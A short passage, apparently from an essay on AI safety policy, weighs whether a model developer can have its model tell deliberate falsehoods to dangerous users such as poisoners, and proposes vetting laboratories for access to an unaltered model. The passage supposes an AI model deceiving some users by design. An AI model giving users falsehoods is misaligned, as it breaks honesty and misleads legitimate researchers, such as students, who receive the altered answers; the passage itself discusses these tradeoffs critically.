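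Falsehoods told for safety are harder to keep separate from honest analysis, because a developer that can't tell a poisoner from an honest chemist can't lie only to the poisoner. It could vet laboratories, as Anthropic does for Mythos, and give those that pass an unaltered model. A vaccine company would probably pass within weeks, but a graduate student at a small university might not know they could apply.
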